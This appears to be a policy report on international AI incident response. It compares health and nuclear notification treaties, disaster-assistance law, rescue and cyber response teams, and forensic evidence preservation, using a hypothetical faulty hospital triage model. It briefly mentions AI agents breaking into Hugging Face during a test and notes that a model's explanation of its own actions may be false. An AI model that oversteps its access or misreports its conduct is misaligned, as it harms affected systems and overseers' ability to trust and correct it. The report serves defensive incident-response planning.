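Governments already accept a duty to warn one another about disease outbreaks. Under the International Health Regulations, a country assesses an unusual health event with four questions:

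1. Is its impact on public health serious?
2. Is it unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of making the assessment. Countries must report a few diseases, including smallpox and any new type of human influenza, regardless of the answers. Gomez and colleagues cite that list as the clearest precedent for their own immediate triggers.

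The triage update would meet this test on the first two questions alone, before anyone had traced the fault or counted the deaths. Most of the AI laws set a higher threshold. The regulations also cover cases where a government doesn't want to report an event, perhaps because it fears trade restrictions. The WHO can consider reports from other sources and ask the country to verify them, and the country must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours. A similar body for AI could act on a report from a hospital or a journalist without waiting for the developer to admit a problem.

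The nuclear rules followed the Chornobyl accident of April 1986. Workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days after the explosion, before the Soviet Union had told its neighbours. Later that year, countries adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It applies when an accident has released, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's safety. The state responsible for the facility must notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then supply details such as the presumed cause and the likely course of the release.

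The health rules put the first duty on the countries where people fall ill, which are C, D and E in the triage case, while the nuclear rules put it on the source country, A. An AI agreement would need both duties, because the ministry in C can see injured patients and the government in A can find out from the developer what changed and who else is using the system.

The nuclear rule is harder to apply to AI in practice, because meteorologists can predict where a radioactive cloud will go, while the only record of where a hosted model is used is a customer list. A would need the power to obtain that list from the developer or the host, and to share enough of it to warn other governments. For an open-weight model there may be no list, in which case A would have to issue a public warning.

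Someone also has to receive the warning. According to IAEA's *Experts Assess Implementation of International Conventions on Nuclear Emergency Response*, governments designate "competent authorities" to send and receive information in a nuclear emergency, and the agency runs a secure platform for these exchanges. The conventions require contact points to be available around the clock. OpenAI's message about Medicare, by contrast, sat in an inbox that staff checked once a day. The authorities also meet every two years, and IAEA's *Strengthening Global Cooperation on Nuclear Emergency Preparedness* reports 268 participants from 113 countries at one such meeting. A health ministry that had met its counterpart in A at a similar meeting would know whom to call.

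### The US-China channel

The United States and China agreed on something similar for AI, at least in outline, in September 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September and left chip export controls out of the proposal. Six days later, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

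The American and Chinese announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), were short. The American text refers to "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence", while the Chinese text refers to "AI incidents". Bessent later said the channel would let either government quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the public statements do not specify who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert.

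These omissions could be dangerous. Christopher LaRoche warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as summarised by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. For example, if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network during a test, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a message from Washington would help only if Beijing believed it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. These would also let officials on both sides get to know one another before an emergency, which is roughly what *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends.

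For now the channel is best regarded as an agreement to build one, since there is little sign that it is working yet. On 10 November Bessent was still describing it as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), and a week later the governments had not announced a date for the November dialogue. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, records that Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks, but it does not mention the channel. It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place.

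Even a working channel would offer little to C, D and E, because it would connect two other governments and nothing in the announcements obliges either to warn a third country that uses its companies' models. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the Shenzhen summit Trump also opposed global rules that could constrain AI. Smaller countries will probably have to seek separate agreements with the United States or with the developers themselves.

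### A nuclear treaty as a template for requests

The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency, the 1986 companion to the Early Notification Convention, covers the help itself. It has had some use. The IAEA notes that countries have called on its assistance network several times in a decade, mostly for smaller accidents such as workers' exposure to industrial radiation sources. Much of the treaty would suit an AI incident, but it was written for cases where one government asks for help and another sends what is needed. In the triage case, the government of A has neither the model nor anyone who understands it.

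Under the nuclear assistance convention, a state that needs help may ask any other party, the IAEA or another intergovernmental organisation, even if the accident began elsewhere. It describes the help it needs or, if it cannot, works this out with the helper. A state that receives a request must decide promptly whether it can help, but it may refuse. An AI version should keep the right to ask for help with a fault that began abroad, because the harmed state will often be in that position. It should also require the developer's home state to forward the request to the developer and the host within hours, and to say which of its legal powers it will use if they refuse. Otherwise the home state could meet its obligations by replying promptly that it has no engineers who know the model.

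The requesting state directs the work overall within its territory, while the helper names a person to supervise its own staff. This would work well for a team visiting a hospital in C, but badly for an engineer in A who is changing a model that D and E also use, since C's ministry should not direct their hospitals' software. An AI agreement could give C authority over its own hospitals and networks and leave the developer in control of the model, with a duty to consult C and warn the other users before changing it. That duty would need an exception for stopping severe harm, or the developer might spend a day consulting while 40 more patients were harmed.

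**Confidentiality.** Both sides must protect confidential information and use it only for the assistance. The helper must also make every effort to coordinate with the requesting state before telling the public about the help it has given. In an AI incident, the confidential information would include patients' records from C and details of the model from A. A strict rule would encourage the developer to be open, but it could stop investigators from warning a hospital in another country whose system has the same fault. The AI clause would need to permit safety warnings and settle whether injured patients could later obtain the findings for a lawsuit. The rule on public statements would have reassured the Australian officials who feared that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before they were ready, but it would need a time limit so that a government could not use it to keep an embarrassing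 incident quiet.

**Reimbursement.** A helper may work free of charge or have the requesting state repay its costs. When deciding whether to charge, it must consider, among other things, where the accident originated and the needs of developing countries. It would be odd for C to pay the developer to repair the developer's own update. A fairer default is for the developer to pay for its own staff, and for access to the model and its records, whenever there are reasonable grounds to suspect the model. If a hospital's settings turned out to be at fault, the developer could recover the money. Developers might respond by charging more in countries they regard as risky, so the agreement might also need a fund to cover disputed costs.

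**Immunities.** The requesting state gives foreign personnel immunity from arrest and legal proceedings for what they do as part of their duties, and it may not seize their equipment. A party can opt out of these obligations when it joins. Independent specialists would probably want the same protection before working on a hospital's systems. The developer's employees are a harder case, because some may have worked on the faulty update and could be witnesses or defendants. Their immunity should cover what they do while helping, but not what they did beforehand. The protection for equipment also needs a limit. Otherwise, someone could take a laptop holding the only copy of the logs out of the country, beyond the reach of C's courts.

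**Claims.** Under the nuclear clause, a state that requests assistance does not sue the helper if the assistance causes death, injury or damage in its territory. The requesting state also handles third-party claims and compensates the helper for harm to the helper's personnel. The clause does not apply to wilful misconduct, and a party may opt out of it or refuse to apply it in cases of gross negligence. An AI version should cover harm from the repair but not from the original fault. Suppose a hurried rollback brings back an old error and injures patients in both C and D. C asked for the rollback and could reasonably bear the claims from its own patients, but D did not ask for anything. Because the nuclear clause covers only the requesting state's own territory or areas under its control, an AI agreement would need a separate rule for D.

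Either side can ask in writing, after consultation, to end the assistance. Nuclear teams then pack up their instruments, but an AI team may still have passwords, remote connections and copies of patient data. The agreement should specify when the team must give these up and which records it must keep for investigators.

### Whether a state must seek and accept help

The Assistance Convention allows a state to ask for help but does not oblige it to. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, went further in its 2016 draft articles on the protection of persons in the event of disasters. Under article 11, a state has a duty to seek assistance to the extent that a disaster manifestly exceeds its national response capacity. Under article 13, the affected state must consent to any external assistance, but it may not withhold consent arbitrarily.

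The argument for these duties is that sovereignty includes responsibility for the people in a country's territory. If a government cannot protect them and refuses help without a good reason, people die because of its pride or suspicion. The usual example is Myanmar in 2008, where the military government held up foreign aid after Cyclone Nargis killed tens of thousands of people. On this view, a duty to ask for help follows from obligations that states already have, such as protecting the right to life.

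Some governments, which see cooperation between states as voluntary, have objected that no such duty exists in customary international law and that outsiders could use it as a pretext for interference. The draft articles partly address these objections by giving the affected state the primary role in directing relief and letting it choose whom to ask and set conditions on the help. They do not authorise anyone to enter without consent, and they create no body to decide when a country's capacity has run out or whether a refusal is arbitrary. The duty to ask is therefore weaker in practice than it sounds, which undermines the objection about interference but also means the duty may achieve less than its supporters hoped.

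The objection is stronger for AI than for storms. Foreign engineers who investigate a hospital network may see patients' records and security weaknesses, and some may work for a company that wants to sell the hospital its next system. A government could have good reasons to refuse a particular team, but it would have a weaker case for refusing every team, including one from a neutral country that could work only on equipment the ministry controls.

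Most AI incidents would fall outside the draft articles. The commission defines a disaster as an event that causes harm such as widespread loss of life, great human suffering or large-scale damage, and that seriously disrupts the functioning of society. The Medicare breach fell far short of this. The triage update might qualify if hospitals had to withdraw the model during an epidemic, but the ministry should have asked for help weeks before that point. An AI agreement would do better to require a government to ask for help when there is something specific it cannot do, such as when people are still being harmed and it cannot identify the cause or stop the harm.

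The draft articles are not binding. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly decided to negotiate a binding treaty based on them and to conclude it by the end of 2027. Such a treaty would help with an AI disaster that met its definition, but the 2016 text does not cover access to models or the duties of a developer's home state. Governments that want such rules would have to write a separate agreement or add them during the negotiations, which could delay a treaty needed for floods and earthquakes.

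### Consent when the help comes from a distance

Under disaster law, consent depends on territory, so a country decides whether a foreign rescue team may enter. In an AI incident, the most useful helper may be an engineer working remotely from another country, so it is easier to work out whose consent matters by looking at what the helper wants to do than at where the helper is.

A foreign specialist who wants to log in to a hospital's network in C needs the agreement of C's government and of the hospital, much as for a visit, and perhaps a legal basis for viewing patients' records from abroad. The requirement should not be weaker for remote access, since someone with an administrator's password can do more damage than someone who is only physically present.

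International law is less settled when there is no such agreement. Britain's attorney general argued in 2018 that no separate rule of sovereignty bars cyber operations that fall short of prohibited intervention in another state's affairs. France's defence ministry took a stricter view in 2019, that producing effects on French territory by digital means may itself breach French sovereignty. A government that disabled a faulty model inside C's hospitals without asking, even with good intentions, might therefore act lawfully under the British view but unlawfully under the French one.

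Changing the model at its source, by contrast, probably does not require C's consent. If A orders the developer to restore the earlier version, it is regulating a company in its own territory, even though the change will affect C's hospitals within minutes. Those hospitals still need notice, because a sudden change may disrupt their work or invalidate their own safety checks. The affected countries may also disagree. C may want the model off at once, while D, with fewer nurses to sort patients by hand, would rather keep a flawed model for another day. If the host can run different versions for different customers, each country can have what it asks for. Otherwise, somebody has to choose for all of them, and neither the nuclear convention nor the draft articles names anyone to do so.

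Logs on computers in B may belong to the developer or the hospitals and may be subject to B's privacy law, and C's consent does not release them. A request for help might therefore need to go to A for the developer's cooperation and to B for the logs, with a copy to D and E because they face the same danger. If the hospitals were running an open-weight model on their own computers, C could authorize almost everything itself, but it could not expect the developer to do the work.

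Foreign helpers will usually get C's consent easily, since C is the country asking for help. But C may struggle to get the agreement of the developer, the host and their governments. The 2016 draft articles only require a state that receives a request to consider it quickly and reply, and the nuclear convention requires little more. Neither would oblige A to make its developer give anyone access to the model.

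## Standing response teams and what an AI team would need

A request for help achieves little unless somebody is ready to answer it. Disaster rescue, radiation safety, epidemiology and computer security all have ways of getting vetted people into a foreign country, or onto a foreign network, within days. Most of these responders have other jobs, and their employers have agreed to release them in an emergency. An AI team could probably work much the same way.

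### Earthquake rescue teams

The International Search and Rescue Advisory Group (INSARAG) is a UN-backed network that sets standards for teams that pull people out of collapsed buildings. Governments and charities run the teams, and specialists from other countries examine them (INSARAG 2021). A candidate team works through a simulated building collapse for 36 hours with its full equipment. If it passes, INSARAG classifies it as light, medium or heavy. A light team can work at one site for 12 hours a day over five days, while a heavy team can work at two sites at once. The classification lasts five years, but a team may have to repeat the exercise sooner if it changes its structure or behaves badly abroad. The country or organisation seeking classification pays for the exercise, and the examiners' own organisations pay the examiners' costs. There are 60 classified teams worldwide, according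 to INSARAG's *Annual Overview 2025* (2026).

An affected state can ask for teams through the UN's senior official in the country, the UN's humanitarian office (OCHA), INSARAG's secretariat or another government. It can specify the size of team it needs, and the request goes onto a restricted website that rescue teams around the world can see. The first team to land sets up a reception centre to register later arrivals, unless the national authorities have already done so. OCHA can also send a UN Disaster Assessment and Coordination (UNDAC) team of experienced emergency managers to help the national authority direct the foreign teams. The national authority stays in charge and decides when rescue work ends. Teams bring enough supplies to support themselves for five to ten days, and the countries that send them normally pay.

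The largest test came after the earthquakes of 6 February 2023 in Türkiye and Syria. According to OCHA's *Future Directions of INSARAG* (2024), the Turkish government asked for help within hours, and the first classified team arrived in just over a day. Forty-nine classified teams with more than 3,500 specialists took part, and the international teams rescued 300 people. For the whole foreign effort, OCHA gives a peak of 199 teams and 9,739 people, while INSARAG (2024), an analysis by Sólveig Thorvaldsdóttir and Andrea Bartolucci, gives about 90 teams and 5,000 people. Türkiye was unusually well prepared because its disaster agency had hosted an INSARAG exercise a year earlier.

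Some teams had practised only surveying an area, ranking the buildings and then searching them, in that order. In Hatay province they found so many people trapped that team leaders agreed to start searching at once and skip forms that would have slowed them down. Thorvaldsdóttir and Bartolucci recommend training on a much wider variety of scenarios.

The response failed more seriously in Syria. About 87% of classified teams had gone to Türkiye, few moved on from there, and only one reached northwest Syria, where the civil war made access difficult. IASC's *Inter-Agency Humanitarian Evaluation of the Response to the Earthquakes* (2025), written for a committee of UN agencies and other aid organisations, concludes that governments' failure to send rescue teams to areas outside Syrian government control led to unnecessary suffering and deaths.

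A faulty AI model could cause a similar rush. In the hypothetical triage case, countries C, D and E would all need help in the same week. But one group of specialists could diagnose the update for all three countries, whereas rescuers have to search every building separately.

### The nuclear agency's network

The IAEA runs the Response and Assistance Network (RANET), through which countries offer and receive help under the Assistance Convention. It is more like a catalogue of skills than a list of complete teams. More than 30 countries have registered specialists who can, for example, find a lost radioactive source, measure contamination, estimate the dose a person received or treat radiation injuries. Each country vouches for its own specialists, which is quicker than a 36-hour examination, but the receiving country learns less about them. The register separates specialists who can travel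 from those who help from their own country, for example by analysing blood samples in a laboratory.

When a request arrives, the agency's emergency centre works with the affected country to identify what it needs and asks suitable members whether they can help. The parties then agree on an action plan that sets out what will be done, who is in charge and who will pay.

One well-documented operation under the convention took place in Georgia in the network's early years. On 2 December 2001, three men gathering firewood near the village of Lia found two hot metal containers and kept warm beside them overnight. The containers held strontium-90, which had powered Soviet equipment. The men soon fell ill, but doctors took about three weeks to identify radiation injuries, and Georgia asked the IAEA for help in early January. Snow and difficult terrain then delayed recovery of the containers until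 2 and 3 February, when workers took turns of about 40 seconds each near them. Hospitals in Paris and Moscow treated the two most badly injured men, one of whom died in 2004.

The foreign specialists could not make up for the late diagnosis. An AI team would face the same difficulty if a hospital took weeks to suspect its software. But RANET's division between travelling and home-based specialists would suit an AI team well, because much of the evidence can be sent abroad in seconds.

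### Outbreak teams before and after Ebola

The WHO set up the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) in 2000. It has more than 250 member institutions, including public health agencies, laboratories and universities. When a country needs help, the WHO tells these institutions which skills and languages it is looking for, and they nominate staff. Those chosen work under WHO direction. Their home institutions normally keep paying their salaries, while the WHO covers travel, insurance and living costs.

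GOARN's specialists mostly investigate outbreaks, while Emergency Medical Teams treat patients. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, some foreign medical teams arrived with poor equipment or no plan for follow-up care, so the WHO wrote minimum standards and later began to classify teams. Type 1 teams treat outpatients, type 2 teams run field hospitals with at least 20 beds and can perform seven major operations a day, and type 3 teams add intensive care. Reviewers inspect each team before it joins the WHO's list. The affected country's health ministry decides which teams to admit, and the teams' own governments or charities usually pay for them.

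The West African Ebola epidemic overwhelmed this system. Guinea reported the outbreak in March 2014, and GOARN specialists arrived within days. But many stayed only a few weeks, and too few people were tracing patients' contacts as the disease spread through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. The WHO did not declare an international emergency until 8 August. In September, treatment centres in Monrovia, Liberia's capital, were still turning patients away for lack of beds. Nearly 60 foreign medical teams eventually came, but by 2016 more than 28,600 people had fallen ill and over 11,300 had died. An independent panel chaired by Barbara Stocking concluded in 2015 that the WHO lacked both the capacity and the organisational culture for a full emergency response.

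The WHO then set up a contingency fund so that it could begin work before donors sent money, and in 2016 it brought its emergency staff into a single programme. It also adapted its standards for medical teams to outbreaks. When the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an Ebola outbreak on 8 May 2018, the WHO released $1 million from the fund the same day. The outbreak ended in July after 54 cases and 33 deaths. The reforms alone do not explain this result, because responders now also had a vaccine. A week after that outbreak ended, Congo declared another in a conflict zone in the east, which killed more than 2,200 people over nearly two years.

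The response in the east also showed that vetting has to cover conduct as well as skill. In 2021 an independent commission identified 83 alleged perpetrators of sexual abuse among the aid workers, including 21 employed by the WHO. An AI team would need similar checks, especially for anyone who meets victims or reads their medical records.

The contingency fund is probably the easiest of these reforms to copy. A ministry that suspects a model has caused harm should not have to spend days finding money to pay investigators.

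### Computer emergency teams

Computer emergency response teams (CERTs) can often help one another remotely. The first opened at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, after a self-copying program called the Morris worm disrupted thousands of computers. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) formed in 1990 and now links several hundred teams around the world. To join, a team needs existing members to sponsor it and check that it can handle sensitive information. Membership provides trusted contacts but no right to assistance. A CERT that needs help asks another, which decides what it can do at its own expense. Larger jobs usually go to commercial firms.

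FIRST also maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that tell recipients how far they may pass information on:

- **Red:** only the individuals who receive it may see it.
- **Amber:** they may share it within their organisation and with clients who need to know. A stricter version excludes clients.
- **Green:** they may share it within their wider community, but not publicly.
- **Clear:** anyone may see it.

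In the triage case, C's ministry could mark its list of affected hospitals red, while the developer could mark the faulty version's number clear so that every hospital could check its own system. The labels are a convention and aren't legally binding. Someone who ignores them mainly risks not being given information next time, which is a weak penalty for a person who never expects to work with the group again.

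In mid-April 2022, a criminal group called Conti locked computers at Costa Rica's finance ministry and demanded $10 million. The government refused to pay, and the attack spread to more than two dozen public bodies. With the tax and customs systems down, businesses lost an estimated $30 million a day. Spain supplied software that blocks ransomware, and the United States, Israel and Microsoft also provided technical help. On 8 May, the day he took office, President Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency. At the end of May, a second group attacked the public health service, which had to shut down its digital records and postpone thousands of appointments. The main tax and customs systems came back only in June. In March 2023, the United States announced $25 million to strengthen the country's cyber defences.

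Friendly governments helped Costa Rica fairly quickly, but the disruption still lasted about two months. Outsiders could offer tools and advice, but rebuilding the systems required people who knew them. The $25 million would have done far more good before the attack.

**The EU Cybersecurity Reserve.** The EU now pays for some of this help in advance. Under the Cyber Solidarity Act, which took effect in February 2025, approved private companies are on call to respond to serious incidents. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs the reserve with €36 million over three years, or about €440,000 per member country per year. EU members and institutions can apply, as can some non-EU countries that belong to the EU's digital funding programme. Applicants must be facing a significant incident and explain what they have already done and what they still need. They should receive an answer within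 48 hours. The companies must protect sensitive information, avoid ownership or management arrangements that could compromise their impartiality, and work in a language the country uses. They spend any unused prepaid hours on testing and training.

There appears to be no public account yet of the reserve handling a major incident, so its speed is unproven. It would also help little in the triage case, because a badly designed update is probably not a cybersecurity incident. But an AI reserve could copy its contracts, which oblige specialists to come. RANET and GOARN cannot require that of their volunteers.

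### The people an AI team would need

Who belongs on an AI team depends on the work it has to do. For the triage update, the main tasks might look like this.

| Task | Specialist | Where the work happens |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on priorities with the ministry and keep the work together | Team leader with emergency experience | In country C |
| Reproduce the fault and compare the two versions | Model evaluators | Remotely |
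| Copy and protect the logs, and look for tampering | Security forensics specialists | At a hospital first, then remotely |
| Check how the hospitals connected the model to their own software | Systems engineer | Mostly remotely |
| Decide which recommendations were dangerous | Triage nurses and emergency doctors | In C or remotely |
| Settle who may see patients' records, and in which country | Data protection lawyers | Mostly remotely |
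| Translate interviews, records and technical terms | Interpreters | Both |
| Keep patients and families informed, and pass on what they report | Victim liaison officer | In C |

The evaluators would usually start with less information than anyone else. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) follows three investigations of the same incident. The developer has white-box access, which includes the model's internals. The company using the model has grey-box access, which covers only part of the system. The outside response team has black-box access, so it can study only the model's inputs and outputs. The team therefore needs people who are good at testing a model from the outside, even if it later obtains more access.

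Evaluators also need to know what they are testing. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends giving investigators the exact version of the model and system, a log of recent changes, and settings such as the one that controls how much the model's answers vary. The systems engineer covers the parts around the model. According to *SoK* (2026), which examines AI in critical infrastructure, these include prompts, the sources the system retrieves information from, and the tools it is allowed to use.

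The sector experts may determine how fast the team can work. To have an 80% chance of telling a 1% error rate from a 3% one, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the evaluators would need to run about 770 past cases through each version. The computing would be quick, but somebody would also have to establish the right recommendation in each case. If that took a nurse three minutes per case, 770 cases would take more than 38 hours, or almost ten hours for four nurses. Hospitals that had just gone back to sorting patients by hand could hardly spare them.

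A first team might therefore have 14 members: a leader, two evaluators, two security specialists, a systems engineer, four clinicians, a lawyer, two interpreters and a liaison officer. Perhaps five of them would travel. An incident at a bank or on an electricity grid would require different sector experts in place of the clinicians, but most of the other roles would stay the same.

INSARAG's 36-hour exercise would be a good model for vetting an AI team. Examiners could give the team a working system with a hidden fault, incomplete logs and a developer who answers slowly, then see whether the team finds the fault without destroying evidence or leaking records. The result should probably expire after a year because AI systems change quickly. The exercises should also vary so that teams don't prepare for only one sequence of events, as some rescue teams in Hatay had done.

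### Remote work and equipment

Some jobs require a visit. A specialist may need to copy a hospital's computers before routine use overwrites the evidence, though local staff could do this under remote guidance if nobody can arrive in time. Someone should also watch nurses use the model, because they may have begun to accept its advice without checking it, and the logs might not show this. Victims should also be able to speak to someone in person.

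The travelling members would need encrypted drives, devices that copy a disk without altering it, clean laptops and their own internet connection. They should bring all of this with them, as rescue teams bring their own food and power, so that they don't have to borrow it from a hospital in trouble.

How much computing the evaluators need depends on the model. If a company hosts it, they mainly need a secure connection and permission to run tests, which they may not get. They can run an open-weight model themselves. One with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on two specialised processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so a server small enough to transport could run it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such processors, before counting the memory it uses while running, so the team would do better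 to rent them. But if C's law keeps patients' records inside the country, the rented computers have to be there too.

The team should also bring its own open AI model to help search the logs, since hosted models blocked this work at Hugging Face. The team should test its model beforehand and check that it is unrelated to the one under suspicion, because a related model could have the same fault.

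### What countries have now

The best broad measurement is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) by the World Internet Conference, a body based in China. It assesses whether each of 24 countries has "relatively stable arrangements" in 22 areas, using public evidence up to the end of August 2026.

| Area | Share of countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Spotting and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
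| Incident response, recovery and review afterwards | About 40% |
| Sharing warnings and holding exercises across borders | Under 30% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Restricting or controlling a system in use | About a fifth |

Roughly ten of the 24 countries have a stable way to respond to an AI incident, and no more than seven regularly practise or share warnings with other countries. The worldwide shares are probably lower, because thirteen of the 24 are rich and only three (Egypt, Ethiopia and India) come from the World Bank's two lower income groups. However, some governments may have plans that they do not publish. It is also hard to judge performance from documents. Australia is in the sample, yet its officials were slow to recognise the nature of the Medicare breach.

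Experts at The Future Society's Athens Roundtable warned that even where a written plan exists, staff may be untrained or may have forgotten training they received long ago, and nobody may have tested the lines of communication under realistic conditions. They also noted that AI safety institutes understand advanced models but cannot compel companies to act, and that the regulators who have legal powers often lack the knowledge to use them. An international team would therefore need contacts in both.

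Governments are unlikely to fill the gap by improvising. In the pilot study by Mengesha and colleagues, the raters judged that governments could not use most of the capabilities in time unless they had prepared them beforehand, especially those that depended on private AI infrastructure. Existing institutions could handle part of a cyber or biological emergency, but in some scenarios where humans lost control of an AI system, up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities were indispensable. The numbers are illustrative, but the pattern fits the experience of Costa Rica, which needed two months even though others were willing to help.

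An incident response playbook, which sets out who does what, is one inexpensive improvement. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank ways of making AI more secure. Playbooks came third for cost-effectiveness but did not make the top ten for importance. *SoK* finds that playbooks written specifically for AI are still at an early stage. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls for national teams that monitor and respond to AI incidents and train with their counterparts abroad. It puts domestic capability first, which makes sense because a foreign team without competent local counterparts will spend its first days explaining the problem.

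### Whether there are enough independent experts

An international AI team might struggle to find impartial staff. The people who best understand advanced models mostly work for the companies that build them or for firms that sell those companies testing and security services. They may own shares in a developer or hope to work for one. An engineer from the triage developer would have reason to blame the hospitals' settings, while one from a rival company would have reason to blame the update.

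Gekker and colleagues' work shows how common these ties are. Four of its 12 authors declared that they worked for companies that could gain from its recommendations. RAND, the American research organisation where several of the others worked, gave independent reviewers the full declaration and asked them to check whether the method or conclusions favoured those companies. That is a reasonable safeguard for a research paper, but a response team has only hours or days, which is too little time for such a review.

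A team could settle most of these questions before an incident. Members would declare their employers, shares and recent job offers when they joined the roster, and the coordinator would exclude anyone with a stake in the developer or a direct competitor. The developer's engineers would still explain the update, since nobody else could do it as well, but they would not run the decisive tests or write the findings. A second evaluator could repeat the most important test.

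Secondments would widen the choice of team members. An engineer might spend a year at an AI safety institute, train with the team and remain on call afterwards. Under GOARN's arrangement, the home institution keeps paying the salary. For an AI team, that institution might be the developer under investigation, so a public fund should pay instead. The fund would have to compete with salaries at AI companies, and a person who planned to return to one might still hesitate to embarrass it.

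These rules deal with bias better than with scarcity, because a secondment moves an expert between employers without adding to the number of experts. But the triage team needs only two model evaluators among its 14 people, and they could work for C, D and E at once. The security specialists, clinicians, lawyers and interpreters come from much larger professions, although they would need some training in AI.

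The shortage would matter more if two serious incidents happened at once, or if one incident also hit the countries that employ the experts. A few INSARAG teams stayed home in February 2023 because their own countries were dealing with disasters. A roster that drew all its evaluators from two or three countries could fail the same way, so a roster should include some evaluators from places that use different models.

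## Finding out what the AI system did and why

Once in place, the team must establish what the AI system did, whether that caused the harm, and what would stop it from happening again. The hospitals in countries C, D and E can stop using the faulty triage model before anyone has these answers, but a ministry that knows only that something is wrong may shut down more than it needs to. Japan's AI safety institute, Japan AISI, warns of such "excessive system-wide suspension" because ordinary computer-incident frameworks do not adequately cover systems whose reasons for a decision nobody can observe.

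### The order of work

The investigation has seven steps, which will overlap in practice. For the triage update, the evidence might look like this.

| Step | Evidence needed | Who holds it | How soon it may be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | Transcripts, logs and the state of running systems | Hospitals, host and developer | Minutes for a running system, weeks for many logs |
| Fix the version and settings | Version number, weights, system prompt and other settings | Developer, host and hospitals | At the next update or change of settings |
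| Rebuild the timeline | Times of the update, each recommendation and each treatment | Developer, host and hospitals | When the shortest-lived log expires |
| Establish whether the AI caused the harm | Patients' records, and what staff did with each recommendation | Hospitals | Years for records, days for staff's memories |
| Reproduce the behaviour | The original inputs and both versions of the model | Hospitals and developer | When somebody deletes either |
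| Find the root cause | Training data, history of changes and internal test results | Developer | Whenever the developer's own rules allow |
| Test the repair | The repaired version, fresh cases and current hospital settings | Developer and hospitals | Little risk, if the earlier version survives for comparison |

In ordinary computer forensics, an investigator can copy a disk and find the same files on it every time. A hosted model, however, may give different answers to the same question, and its developer may replace it without telling the hospitals. A fault may come from training that took place months earlier and left no trace in the hospitals' logs. Investigators can ask the model to explain what it did, but the explanation may be false.

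### Preserving the records

AI Investigations, a draft playbook from June 2026, recommends saving evidence in the order it is likely to be lost, starting with the live session and the computer's memory, followed by local files, the provider's logs, the records of any tools the agent used, and whatever the agent left elsewhere. Responders should first revoke the agent's passwords and access tokens, then pause the program rather than end it, because ending it erases what was in memory.

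Much of this advice assumes that the responders control the computer running the AI system. The triage model runs in country B, so the hospitals cannot pause the computer it runs on. They can save their own records, and C's ministry can ask the developer and the host to suspend routine deletion. The ministry should send that request on the first day, without waiting to find out whether the model caused the harm.

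There may be little time to save the records. OpenAI's published defaults keep records of requests from business software for only 30 days, according to Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026). If the triage developer had the same rule and first heard from the hospitals two weeks after the update, it would delete the records of the earliest faulty decisions about 16 days later. If nobody had noticed the problem for 54 days, as with the Medicare breach, those records would already have been deleted.

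Customers often cannot supply the missing information. In slides prepared for a US government audience, Amazon Web Services (2026) reports that they typically lack several kinds of records, including logs of inputs and outputs, a history of model versions, and traces of agents' decisions. Amazon has a commercial interest here because it sells logging services, but a triage investigation would need at least the input and output logs and the version history.

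Darinor suggests collecting this evidence in the harness, the software that connects an agent to its model and tools, because everything the model receives passes through it. In the triage case, the equivalent is the hospital program that sends patients' details to the model. That program could save each input and recommendation, along with the model's version and settings, in the hospital's own medical records. The hospital could then keep its zero-retention agreement with the supplier and still have records to investigate. These records would take up some storage, and the hospital would have another sensitive file to protect.

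Whoever copies a record should also calculate its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and note the time and their name. A court or a suspicious foreign government might ask for proof that the security team had not changed the record. Losey's *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence* calls the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident a warning about the records that security teams will have to preserve, understand and defend.

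The choice of what evidence to save can bias the investigation. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an early proposal for dividing up the work, recommends preserving evidence before a preferred explanation becomes the official one. If the triage system's developer assumed that hospital settings were at fault, its engineers might save the settings and overwrite the update. The developer should keep a sealed copy of the faulty version even after restoring the earlier one.

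### Fixing the version and settings

The product's name is not enough to identify the model, because a company can put a new model behind the same name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 model. Its accuracy in judging whether numbers were prime appeared to fall from 98% to 2%.

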